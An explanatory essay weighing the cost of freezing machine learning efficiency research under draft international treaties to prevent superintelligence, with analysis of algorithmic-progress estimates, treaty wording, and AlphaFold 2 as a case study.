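# The scientific and economic cost of freezing machine learning efficiency research for decades

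## What efficiency research is and how to count the cost of stopping it

In machine learning, programs acquire their abilities from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Broadly, these systems have improved because developers used more computation and because researchers found ways to get more out of each unit of it. Efficiency research looks for ways to reach a given AI capability with less computation, or a higher capability with the same amount.

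Some proposals to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) would outlaw efficiency research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a worldwide halt. It would limit the size of training runs and restrict research into better algorithms, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" but consider the sacrifice justified. Estimating that loss requires knowing what the banned research does.

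### Training, inference and four kinds of saving

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next fragment of a text and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeated over trillions of fragments. Inference is running the model after training, for instance to answer a question.

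Both are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per fragment of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments needs roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the computation used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

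Efficiency research lowers this bill in several ways. The best-known saving came from a change of architecture, the layout of the calculation inside the model. Until 2017 the usual choice for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, which replaced it, compares all the words of a passage with one another in parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both types for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a lax standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

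Changes in training method can improve efficiency without changing the architecture. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text for the amount of computation used. Training smaller models on more text, in proportions known as the Chinchilla rule, reaches the same accuracy with a quarter to half of the computation at the scale of the largest models of the time.

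Lowering numerical precision means rounding numbers so that a computer can store each one in fewer binary digits, such as 16 or 8 instead of 32. Shorter numbers take less memory and suitable chips process them faster, but the rounding errors can ruin a training run, so researchers must work out which steps can tolerate them. Lower precision reduces the time and memory needed for each FLOP but not the number of FLOP, so a legal limit counted in FLOP does not capture the saving.

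Multi-query attention is a good example of efficiency research on inference. To generate each new word, a transformer reads stored data about all the preceding text, and it normally keeps many parallel sets of that data. Multi-query attention keeps one shared set, so the chip fetches far less from memory per word.

None of the four is specific to one application. A chemist's model and a chatbot can use the same technique, which affects what an exemption can save.

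### How fast the computation falls

Algorithmic progress is the measured result of efficiency research, usually stated as the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed capability falls each year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, makes a simple comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025). The two models took about the same amount of computation to train, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap implies that the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

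The figure that most later work starts from is about 3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assembled some 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores at predicting text. They began with a scaling law, an equation that gives the prediction error L from the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

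The other letters are constants. They then let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially over time, and fitted the growth rate to the data. In their preferred fit, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The data stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

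A newer estimate doubles the rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged 38 tests into one capability scale and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training computation F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of algorithms and data. Estimating k requires families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. The estimate uses three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models (the most capable of their day), so the computation required for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. That factor is uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives 4, with an interval extending down to 1, which would mean no progress.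 Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, with an interval extending up to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published in the same month, takes a level of capability, notes how much computation the first model to reach it used, and tracks how the least computation needed to match it falls over time. The median across capability levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

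Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the studies measure different things. MIRI's number measures catch-up, which is how quickly followers can match an ability that already exists. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the ability is possible, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training computation, but which depended on BERT having already been built. The catch-up rate is therefore a better guide to how fast an existing ability comes to need less computation and spreads than to how fast anyone reaches a new one.

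The catch-up method is also noisy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports estimates for individual capability levels that range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic in the discussion below it pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models get part of their score from extra computation at inference, which the method doesn't count. The critic still thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress.

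A deeper problem with all of these numbers is that they rest on the assumption that discoveries arrive steadily over time. Gundlach and colleagues did not find that pattern. The changes they tested one by one on small models together improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10. Two discoveries, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of computation, and both help more as training runs grow. If they are right, a good part of measured algorithmic progress came from applying two old ideas with larger budgets. A freeze that began today would then forgo less than the headline rate implies, since both ideas are public and developers could go on using them. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments used models of under 30 million parameters and the conclusion extrapolates across several orders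 of magnitude. The Epoch AI essay suggests that better training data explains much of the remaining progress.

The best guess in the Epoch AI essay, which is the writer's own and not the institute's, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Those figures all concern training. For inference, work quoted in the MIRI post estimates that algorithmic progress lowers prices by around 3 times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The data support little more precision than "several times a year", and compounding magnifies the uncertainty. Ten years at 3 times a year gives a factor of 59,000, while ten years at 6 gives 60 million. Extending one of these curves is therefore too unreliable a way to estimate the cost of a freeze lasting decades.

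### Comparing two paths

A sounder way to count the cost is to compare what people would achieve over the same period with and without the freeze. The difference is the forgone benefit. Some of this loss is delay. If the ban ends after twenty years, many discoveries arrive late, and people who needed them in the meantime go without. Researchers would also work in permitted fields during the freeze, and the value of what they produced there should be subtracted from the loss.

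Scher and colleagues would keep existing AI systems available during a freeze, and hospitals, firms and laboratories that have barely begun to use them would go on adopting them for years. Any benefit that today's models could deliver through wider use would be available with or without the freeze, so it doesn't count as a loss. Estimates of what AI in general will do for medicine or growth therefore far overstate the losses from a freeze.

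The effects of a compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP in one training run, should be counted separately from those of the freeze. The two are usually packaged together, because every efficiency gain lets a developer fit a more capable model under the cap, as *The Closing Window* (2026) describes. But judging by recent language models, a cap mainly holds back the best models, while a freeze mainly holds back cheap ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, 80 to 90% of performance came from training compute. Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on the study's test fell fiftyfold.

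The part of that finding about frontier models is open to dispute. Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale implies that better algorithms and data would have raised frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year with no growth in computation, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5. That is more than half of the total rise of 0.55 units a year. Mertens and colleagues relied mainly on a single benchmark, and their data end just as reasoning models were becoming dominant, so they probably underestimate efficiency's share of recent progress.

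Where the freeze and the cap both apply, only the losses that the freeze adds to those from the cap should count against it. Once computation per run is fixed, efficiency research becomes the main remaining way to improve models, so banning it would lose more progress than the record of a decade of heavy computation suggests. However, a University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. A cap alone would have slowed some of them.

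A freeze on efficiency research can harm science and the economy in three ways. First, specialised models, built for a single domain such as protein structure or weather, often use methods invented for language or images. An exemption for application-specific research would let their builders keep working, but they would still lose the general methods that the freeze kept others from discovering. Second, general-purpose models, which are trained for many tasks, would improve more slowly in both capability and price, affecting biologists who use them to write code as well as call centres. Third, science would become less open, because a ban on a kind of knowledge has to cover papers, shared code and conversations between colleagues, and it can make researchers cautious even about work that remains legal.

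### A freeze in January 2017

Forecasts of undiscovered methods are guesswork, so it helps to imagine that a freeze had begun in January 2017, five months before researchers at Google published the transformer. For any later result, we can list the methods it depends on and exclude those that came from general research after that date. We can then ask whether older methods, or work by specialists under an exemption, could have taken their place. If not, we count the result as a benefit lost to the freeze.

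For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the transformer was equivalent to a 7-fold increase in computation, with an interval from 3 to 46, or nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 77-fold gain over the LSTM at 2017 training budgets and a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets, which rises to 3,360-fold when later improvements are included. By that last estimate, a developer limited to the LSTM in 2023 would have got no more from a full computing budget than a rival using modern methods got from 1/3,360 of it. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the loss is equivalent to nearly six years of growth.

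The estimated loss depends heavily on the freeze date. If the freeze began in January 2018, after the transformer was published, the loss by 2023 would be about 10 times instead of 3,360. A freeze in January 2017, just before the largest known advance, gives something near the worst case for language models, not the average. But nobody drafting a ban then could have known that the transformer would be published that June, and someone drafting one today could not foresee the next advance either.

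"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) presented the transformer as a system for machine translation, so a lenient regulator might have exempted the work as an application. A strict regulator could have classed it as general research into architectures.

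## What the draft treaties would forbid and allow

Two draft treaties are worded in enough detail to test how a regulator would treat a paper like the one on the transformer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The November 2025 MIRI report by Scher and colleagues reworks that draft. In both, Article IV limits the size of training runs and Article VIII restricts research, on the reasoning that a limit on computation alone would protect less each year as algorithms improved.

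### Limits on training runs

Both drafts ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in advance and accept monitoring. They need no permission for runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

The ceiling is less than a hundredth of what the largest runs now use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025. A 70-billion-parameter model that takes 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train would still be legal with approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it chose these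 numbers partly because it is uncertain how many FLOP a dangerous system would need.

Both drafts treat all further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training and ban it above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. A hospital adapting an existing language model to medical records would have to stay within that lower limit.

The drafts set different rules for training runs in the monitored band. In the website draft, an international agency has 30 days to respond to a report, and silence counts as approval, although the agency can extend the deadline. The MIRI report is stricter and requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. It also limits the training code to techniques on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day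 to day.

The whitelist could greatly affect specialised models, because it applies to every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, whatever the model is for. A materials scientist might legally invent a new training method but be unable to use it at that scale until the agency added it to the list.

Both drafts allow exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agency's Director-General considers safe. An exception can let a project go above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs in the monitored band. In the website draft, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-member Executive Council. In the MIRI report, the technical body grants exceptions, but any member of the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) can veto them.

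### The two versions of Article VIII

The differences over research are larger than those over training runs.

| Subject | Website draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Restricts improvements to frontier methods that raise capability or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use" | Restricts improvements to the training of general-purpose systems that "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to develop such systems |
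| Decentralised training | Restricts distributed training and training methods optimised for consumer hardware | Restricts distributed training that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods optimised to evade the FLOP limits |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricts all research into it | Restricts it if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
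| Chips | Restricts advances in fabrication and better chip designs | Restricts the same |
| Specialised applications | No exemption from the research ban | Exempts them if they do not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The website draft restricts work on algorithms very broadly. Article II defines the methods used to create frontier models as including architectures, optimisers, data curation, data generation, ways of splitting work between chips, and training algorithms. Article VIII restricts any improvement to these methods, however small, that makes AI more efficient. Because the wording extends to "deployment, or use", it also covers research that makes finished models cheaper to run, and so would have covered multi-query attention.

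The MIRI report looks much narrower, since it restricts only large improvements to general-purpose systems. But it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" or "dramatically". If algorithms improve threefold a year through many modest gains, a literal reading might allow each gain even though together they would defeat the treaty's purpose.

In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", and they include algorithms for inference. This goes much further than the article and closes the gap. A regulator who followed the commentary would enforce a ban close to the one in the website draft, at least for general-purpose AI. Lawyers would normally start from the treaty text, which favours the narrow reading. But the agency could redraw the boundary, and since it would be set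 up to stop algorithmic progress, it would have little reason to allow small steps. The broad reading therefore seems the safer assumption when estimating costs.

The drafts also differ on AI that doesn't learn from data as today's models do. The website draft restricts research into every such paradigm. Scher and colleagues want the option to restrict brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms (which improve programs by random variation and selection) or systems built from hand-written logical rules, if any of these seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Both drafts define AI broadly, as software for tasks that require cognition, planning or learning. Under that definition, the website draft could cover research on a rule-based program for scheduling operating theatres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too broad and that it shouldn't apply to obviously safe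 software such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

Only the MIRI report exempts specialised applications from the research ban. It encourages application-specific work in fields including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, provided that the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This condition depends on what a method does, regardless of what its inventor intended. The opening paragraph of Article VIII exempts applied research that doesn't advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels" (artificial superintelligence), but the later paragraph on the exemption omits those words. A drug-discovery method that also made chatbots slightly better would arguably be allowed under the opening paragraph but banned under the later one.

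Under the website draft, a team working on proteins could get an exception for a large training run, but no exemption covers inventing a better training method.

### Controlled research, prohibited research and chips

Both drafts would have a Research Controls division sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited (the website draft calls the second class "banned"). Scientists could continue controlled research, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research. Neither draft assigns any topic to either class, so work on more efficient training could stop entirely or continue under supervision, and the harm to science could differ greatly between the two.

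The Director-General can also immediately change the definition of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, by majority in the website draft and by consensus in the MIRI report. Researchers can ask the division to clarify or alter the definition, but a laboratory planning a five-year project couldn't count on its topic remaining legal.

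Both drafts forbid countries to share prohibited research or help anyone carry it out. The forbidden help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that nobody could evade the ban by splitting a project between countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The clause covers only prohibited research, though neither draft guarantees a right to publish controlled work.

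It is also unclear whether universities could still teach methods that were public before the treaty. The whitelist in the MIRI report implies that they could teach at least the approved methods, since developers would need people who know how to use them.

*Article IX* of the website draft requires each country to have an agency that explains the restrictions to researchers, penalises violations and contains restricted discoveries that people make by accident. The MIRI report has the same provisions. Inspectors could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that countries consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Such penalties would lead careful scientists to stay well away from an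 unclear boundary, so the ban would probably also deter research that it doesn't forbid.

Both drafts restrict advances in manufacturing AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones, however small the gain. Manufacturers could continue to make existing designs under monitoring, although under the MIRI report, the Executive Council could cap yearly production. Scher and colleagues object to efficient chips partly because a data centre that draws less electricity is easier to hide. Their definition of an AI chip may include hardware designed for other purposes that can be used for AI. The restriction could therefore affect scientists whose simulations use no AI but run on the same processors.

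### Four test cases

Neither draft discusses the following cases. The readings are interpretations of the wording and not positions that the drafters have taken.

An engineer could make attention, the transformer's comparison of words, run faster by rewriting its code so that the chip fetches data from memory less often. The results would be identical.

In the website draft, the clause on improving frontier methods applies to a routine that makes training more efficient. It may not cover a routine that speeds up only inference, because the definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters. But the clause itself names efficiency in "use", which suggests that it does cover such a routine.

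In the MIRI report, the clause on training general-purpose systems applies if the saving is dramatic, and doubling the speed might not be enough. The routine performs the same number of FLOP as before, so a lawyer could also dispute whether it reduces "computational resources" at all. The commentary would remove most of that doubt and restrict the routine. The exemption would be little help even to an engineer employed by a hospital, because nothing in the routine is specific to medicine.

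A researcher might invent a new optimiser, the rule that decides how much to adjust each parameter after an error, and first try it on a protein model. The website draft names optimisers among frontier methods, so its clause on improving those methods probably applies whatever kind of model the inventor tested it on. The inventor's best defence would be that an optimiser that helps only with proteins doesn't improve any method frontier developers use.

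The MIRI report permits the work under its exemption if the optimiser doesn't advance general capabilities. But the optimiser operates on parameters and errors, which look much the same in a protein model and a language model. The only reliable way to find out whether it transfers is to train a language model with it, and that experiment may be restricted research. The inventor could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, but the division would also need to run the test to find out reliably.

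Even if the division allowed the research, the whitelist would keep the optimiser out of protein models trained with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP until the agency approved it. If someone later noticed that it worked well on text, the provision on accidental discoveries would require it to be reported and contained. A team could therefore lose the right to publish a method that was legal when the work began. This case shows the exemption's weakness most clearly of the four, because the exemption depends on a fact that nobody knows at the start.

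Suppose a programmer devises a number format that stores each parameter of a diagnostic model in 4 bits instead of 16, so that a hospital can run the model on ordinary computers. The website draft restricts improvements in the efficiency of "deployment, or use", so its clause on frontier methods probably applies. The exclusion for techniques that don't change parameters is unlikely to cover the format, because rounding changes the stored values. If the hospital also trained models in the new format, the clause on training methods for consumer hardware could apply too.

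The MIRI report is more favorable to the hospital. It lists medical diagnostics as an exempt field, and a format for running a finished model doesn't reduce the computation required to develop a general-purpose one. This suggests that the programmer may proceed. However, the same format would also work for a chatbot, and the commentary extends the ban to inference algorithms. If the format needed new circuits to run quickly, the clause on more efficient AI chips would apply, and that clause has no medical exception of its own.

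Article VII of both drafts also lets the agency restrict the numerical precision at which monitored chips operate, to help inspectors distinguish AI from other work. A hospital that used a large data centre might therefore be unable to use the numerical format there, even though the format was legal.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. A weather forecaster can start with pure noise and have the model turn it, step by step, into a plausible state of the atmosphere. Repeating this with different noise gives a range of possible forecasts.

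This is the most likely of the four to be allowed under the MIRI report. Climate modelling is among the exempt fields, and although weather forecasting isn't named, the list ends with "other specialized applications". A method that handled the physics of the atmosphere or the geometry of the globe would almost certainly qualify. The general part of the technique is less certain to qualify, because image and video generators also use diffusion. A way to reach a good forecast in 5 steps instead of 50 might reduce the computation those generators need too. It is unclear from the text whether generating images counts as a general cognitive capability.

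The website draft has no exemption for weather forecasting. If diffusion is one of the methods used to create frontier models, the clause on improving those methods restricts work on faster diffusion, whether for forecasts or for video. A change that helps only weather models would probably be lawful, because it wouldn't improve frontier methods.

### How narrow the ban would be

Scher and colleagues hope that the restriction will cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", though they accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within the field. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and list costs to industry and financial markets, as well as forgone AI capabilities, among the downsides of their agreement. Their hope is reasonable for methods that are useful in only one domain, but much less convincing for the optimiser and the number format, because medicine and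 chemistry share these techniques with general-purpose AI.

Critics of the wider campaign call its demands sweeping. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their proposal "extreme" and a "complete ban on research into a general purpose technology" that already benefits health and productivity. The review is about the book, not the MIRI report, and its description would be wrong for the report, which would let people keep using existing models, train small ones freely and do specialised research. The description is more accurate for the website draft, which restricts even small reductions in the cost of running AI and all research into alternatives to machine learning, although some of that work could continue as controlled research.

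The drafters don't present either text as finished. In the annotations to the website draft, its writers admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. One of the MIRI report's co-authors told a reader that the team didn't have good answers about what the details of Article VIII should be.

The reader had suggested several ways to draw the line, and two of them show how difficult it is. One would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions. This rule is easy to apply, but it would allow the new optimiser and other general methods under a specialised label. The other would ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. That would ban general methods, including the optimiser if it worked on language, but also much of what specialists would want to invent.

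Work published in 2026 has not settled the matter. The conference version of the report keeps the same FLOP limits, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, repeats the research restrictions and the exemption without changing their substance. A month later, Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examined how countries could check that others were obeying a research ban, but left open which research the ban would cover. MIRI's list of technical governance publications runs to September 2026 and includes no revised draft of the agreement.

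## Protein structure prediction and drug development

The MIRI report's proposal would allow application-specific research to continue in drug discovery and other fields. AlphaFold 2, the best-known specialised model in biology, is therefore a good test of how much this exemption would preserve. Google DeepMind presented the system in 2020, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

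AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids from DNA is cheap. Finding the structure by experiment can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Biologists have published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, but they know hundreds of millions of sequences.

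### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two stages. Before the first stage, ordinary search software looks for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences in a table, with one row per protein and one column per position. This table holds clues about the protein's shape. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often occurs with a compensating mutation at the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in the folded protein.

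The first stage, the Evoformer, works on this table and on a second one that has an entry for every pair of positions. It applies the transformer's attention mechanism along the rows and columns of the first table and uses the correlations it finds to update the second. The pair table also has to describe a physically possible shape. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the Evoformer adjusts each pair using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. The two tables exchange information in each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks.

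The second stage builds the structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, starts them all at the same point, and moves them using a form of attention that accounts for distances in space. The network then feeds its output back through both stages several times. It also estimates its error at each position, so biologists know which parts of a prediction to trust.

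The developers trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. They then used a first version to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new version on these and the experimental structures together. During training they also hid random entries in the sequence table and had the network fill them in, a technique from the language model BERT.

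In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test on unpublished protein structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

The system's attention, fill-in exercise and training on its own predictions came from research on language and images, while its sequence table, triangle rule, spatial geometry and archive came from biology and physics. *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2* describes the Evoformer as the most crucial component and as a derivative of the transformer. Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that many of them contributed to the accuracy.

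### AlphaFold 2 under a 2017 freeze

DeepMind could not have built AlphaFold 2 as it did under a freeze starting in January 2017. The freeze would have ruled out the transformer, BERT, and the later image research behind AlphaFold 2's row-and-column attention and its training on predicted structures.

The first AlphaFold, from 2018, probably could have been built under a freeze on efficiency research. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes it as a convolutional network, which was standard in image recognition well before 2017. The network predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure adjusted a structure to fit them. It won that year's CASP comfortably. In the category for proteins without a known relative to copy from, its summed score was 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up. But as Hill and Stein note, scientists didn't consider it good enough to replace experiments.

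Specialists working under an exemption might have closed part of the gap. Translation systems had used attention as an add-on to other networks since 2014, before the transformer existed. Jumper and colleagues also found that a version of the triangle step without attention still gives high accuracy when it replaces the attention-based version. However, the runner-up in 2020 had access to every published method and still had nearly three times the winner's error. An exemption would have protected work on triangles of amino acids, but it would have been much less help in developing row-and-column attention, because that method also improves models of text and images. A delay of several years therefore seems more likely than either no loss or a permanent one.

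AlphaFold 2 would remain in use under a freeze that began today, but we would lose the next advance of this kind. AlphaFold 2's record gives some idea of what such an advance is worth.

### What it did for research

Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold. On its impact page, it claims that the database of predicted structures has saved "hundreds of millions" of years of research. That figure is plausible only if biologists would otherwise have determined some 200 million structures by experiment, and they would not have. Hill and Stein examined about 547,000 well-catalogued proteins and found that only 14% appeared in any paper on a topic other than structure between 2017 and 2024.

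Hill and Stein's own method is more informative. Only about 8% of those proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2's predictions came out in July 2021. A prediction added little for these proteins but provided new information about the rest. Hill and Stein compared how research on the two groups changed, and found that basic research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. When they also counted proteins with a fairly similar relative in the archive as solved, the increase was 7 to 17%.

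Hill and Stein also thought experimenters might solve fewer structures once AlphaFold 2 could predict them, but the number of new experimental structures hardly changed. Laboratories use the predictions as a starting point. To interpret X-ray data from a crystal, a biologist usually begins with a similar structure that has already been solved. When no such structure existed, biologists were using an AlphaFold prediction in over half of the cases where they reported a starting structure by the end of the study. Experiments remain necessary partly because a protein changes shape when a drug or another protein binds to it. A careful comparison that Hill and Stein cite also found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

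A second evaluation looks more favourable. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), which Google DeepMind supported, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a baseline of other structural biologists. This is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's flat total unless adopters would have submitted more anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to limit that problem. But Hill and Stein cite other work showing that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the tool, so the flat total is the better guide to what the field gained.

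In the same study, papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles, and 23 to 34% more likely to be cited in patents. But other leading advances in structural biology, including some that used no AI, had similar effects on patents, publication rates and citations. If a freeze pushed talented people towards those other methods, their work would offset part of the loss.

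Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards the newly predicted proteins in the three years after release, although the estimate is noisy. They counted early laboratory tests of whether candidate molecules act on a protein. A shortage of promising proteins is probably not the reason. By one estimate they cite, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein suspect that a structure isn't enough to start a drug programme when nobody knows what the protein does in disease, and that learning this still requires work in cells and animals.

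### Newer biology models and the training limit

Models released since AlphaFold 2 do more than predict protein structures. AlphaFold 3 also predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and small molecules, alone or bound to proteins, as *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* explains. RFdiffusion3 uses diffusion to design new proteins. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a survey by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls recent progress in such tools "steady, incremental", and nothing in the survey suggests a second jump as large as the one in 2020.

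Other developers have applied the methods of language models to biology, which takes far more computation. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on protein sequences and used it to design a new fluorescent protein. The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, written after the model had been in use for a year, describes designs for whole phage genomes, each with just 11 genes, as a step towards treating infections with phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

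AlphaFold 2, ESM3 and Evo 2 fall on both sides of the draft treaties' ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Model | Training computation | Status under the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | At most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per run | Free |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 7% above the ceiling |
| Evo 2, largest version | About 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | More than twice the ceiling |

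The figure for AlphaFold 2 is calculated from its hardware and training time. Jumper and colleagues used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each core peaks at about 60 trillion FLOP a second, but actual training is well below that rate. The team also trained a preliminary model and five final ones, so a regulator who added the runs together could put the project in the monitored band above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. FMAI Hub's *Evo 2*, a third-party page, puts Evo 2 at about 150 times AlphaFold's computation, which would make AlphaFold's total roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, at least the right order of magnitude.

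The training compute figure for ESM3 comes from its developers' preprint, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique fragments of data, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per fragment gives only 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The two figures agree if the network went through the data between two and three times, which is plausible. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* also gives a total of over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* reports 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA for Evo 2, which gives 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the same rule.

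Nobody could legally train a bigger successor to either large model without a special exception. Under the ceiling, the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data can't exceed about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A model trained on all of Evo 2's data could therefore have only 18 billion parameters, compared with Evo 2's 40 billion. Laboratories could still collect new data, but training on it would use up part of the same budget. Once developers have found the best balance between size and data, they can improve the model only by choosing better data or getting better performance from each FLOP. The website draft restricts both kinds of work, at least where frontier models use the same methods.

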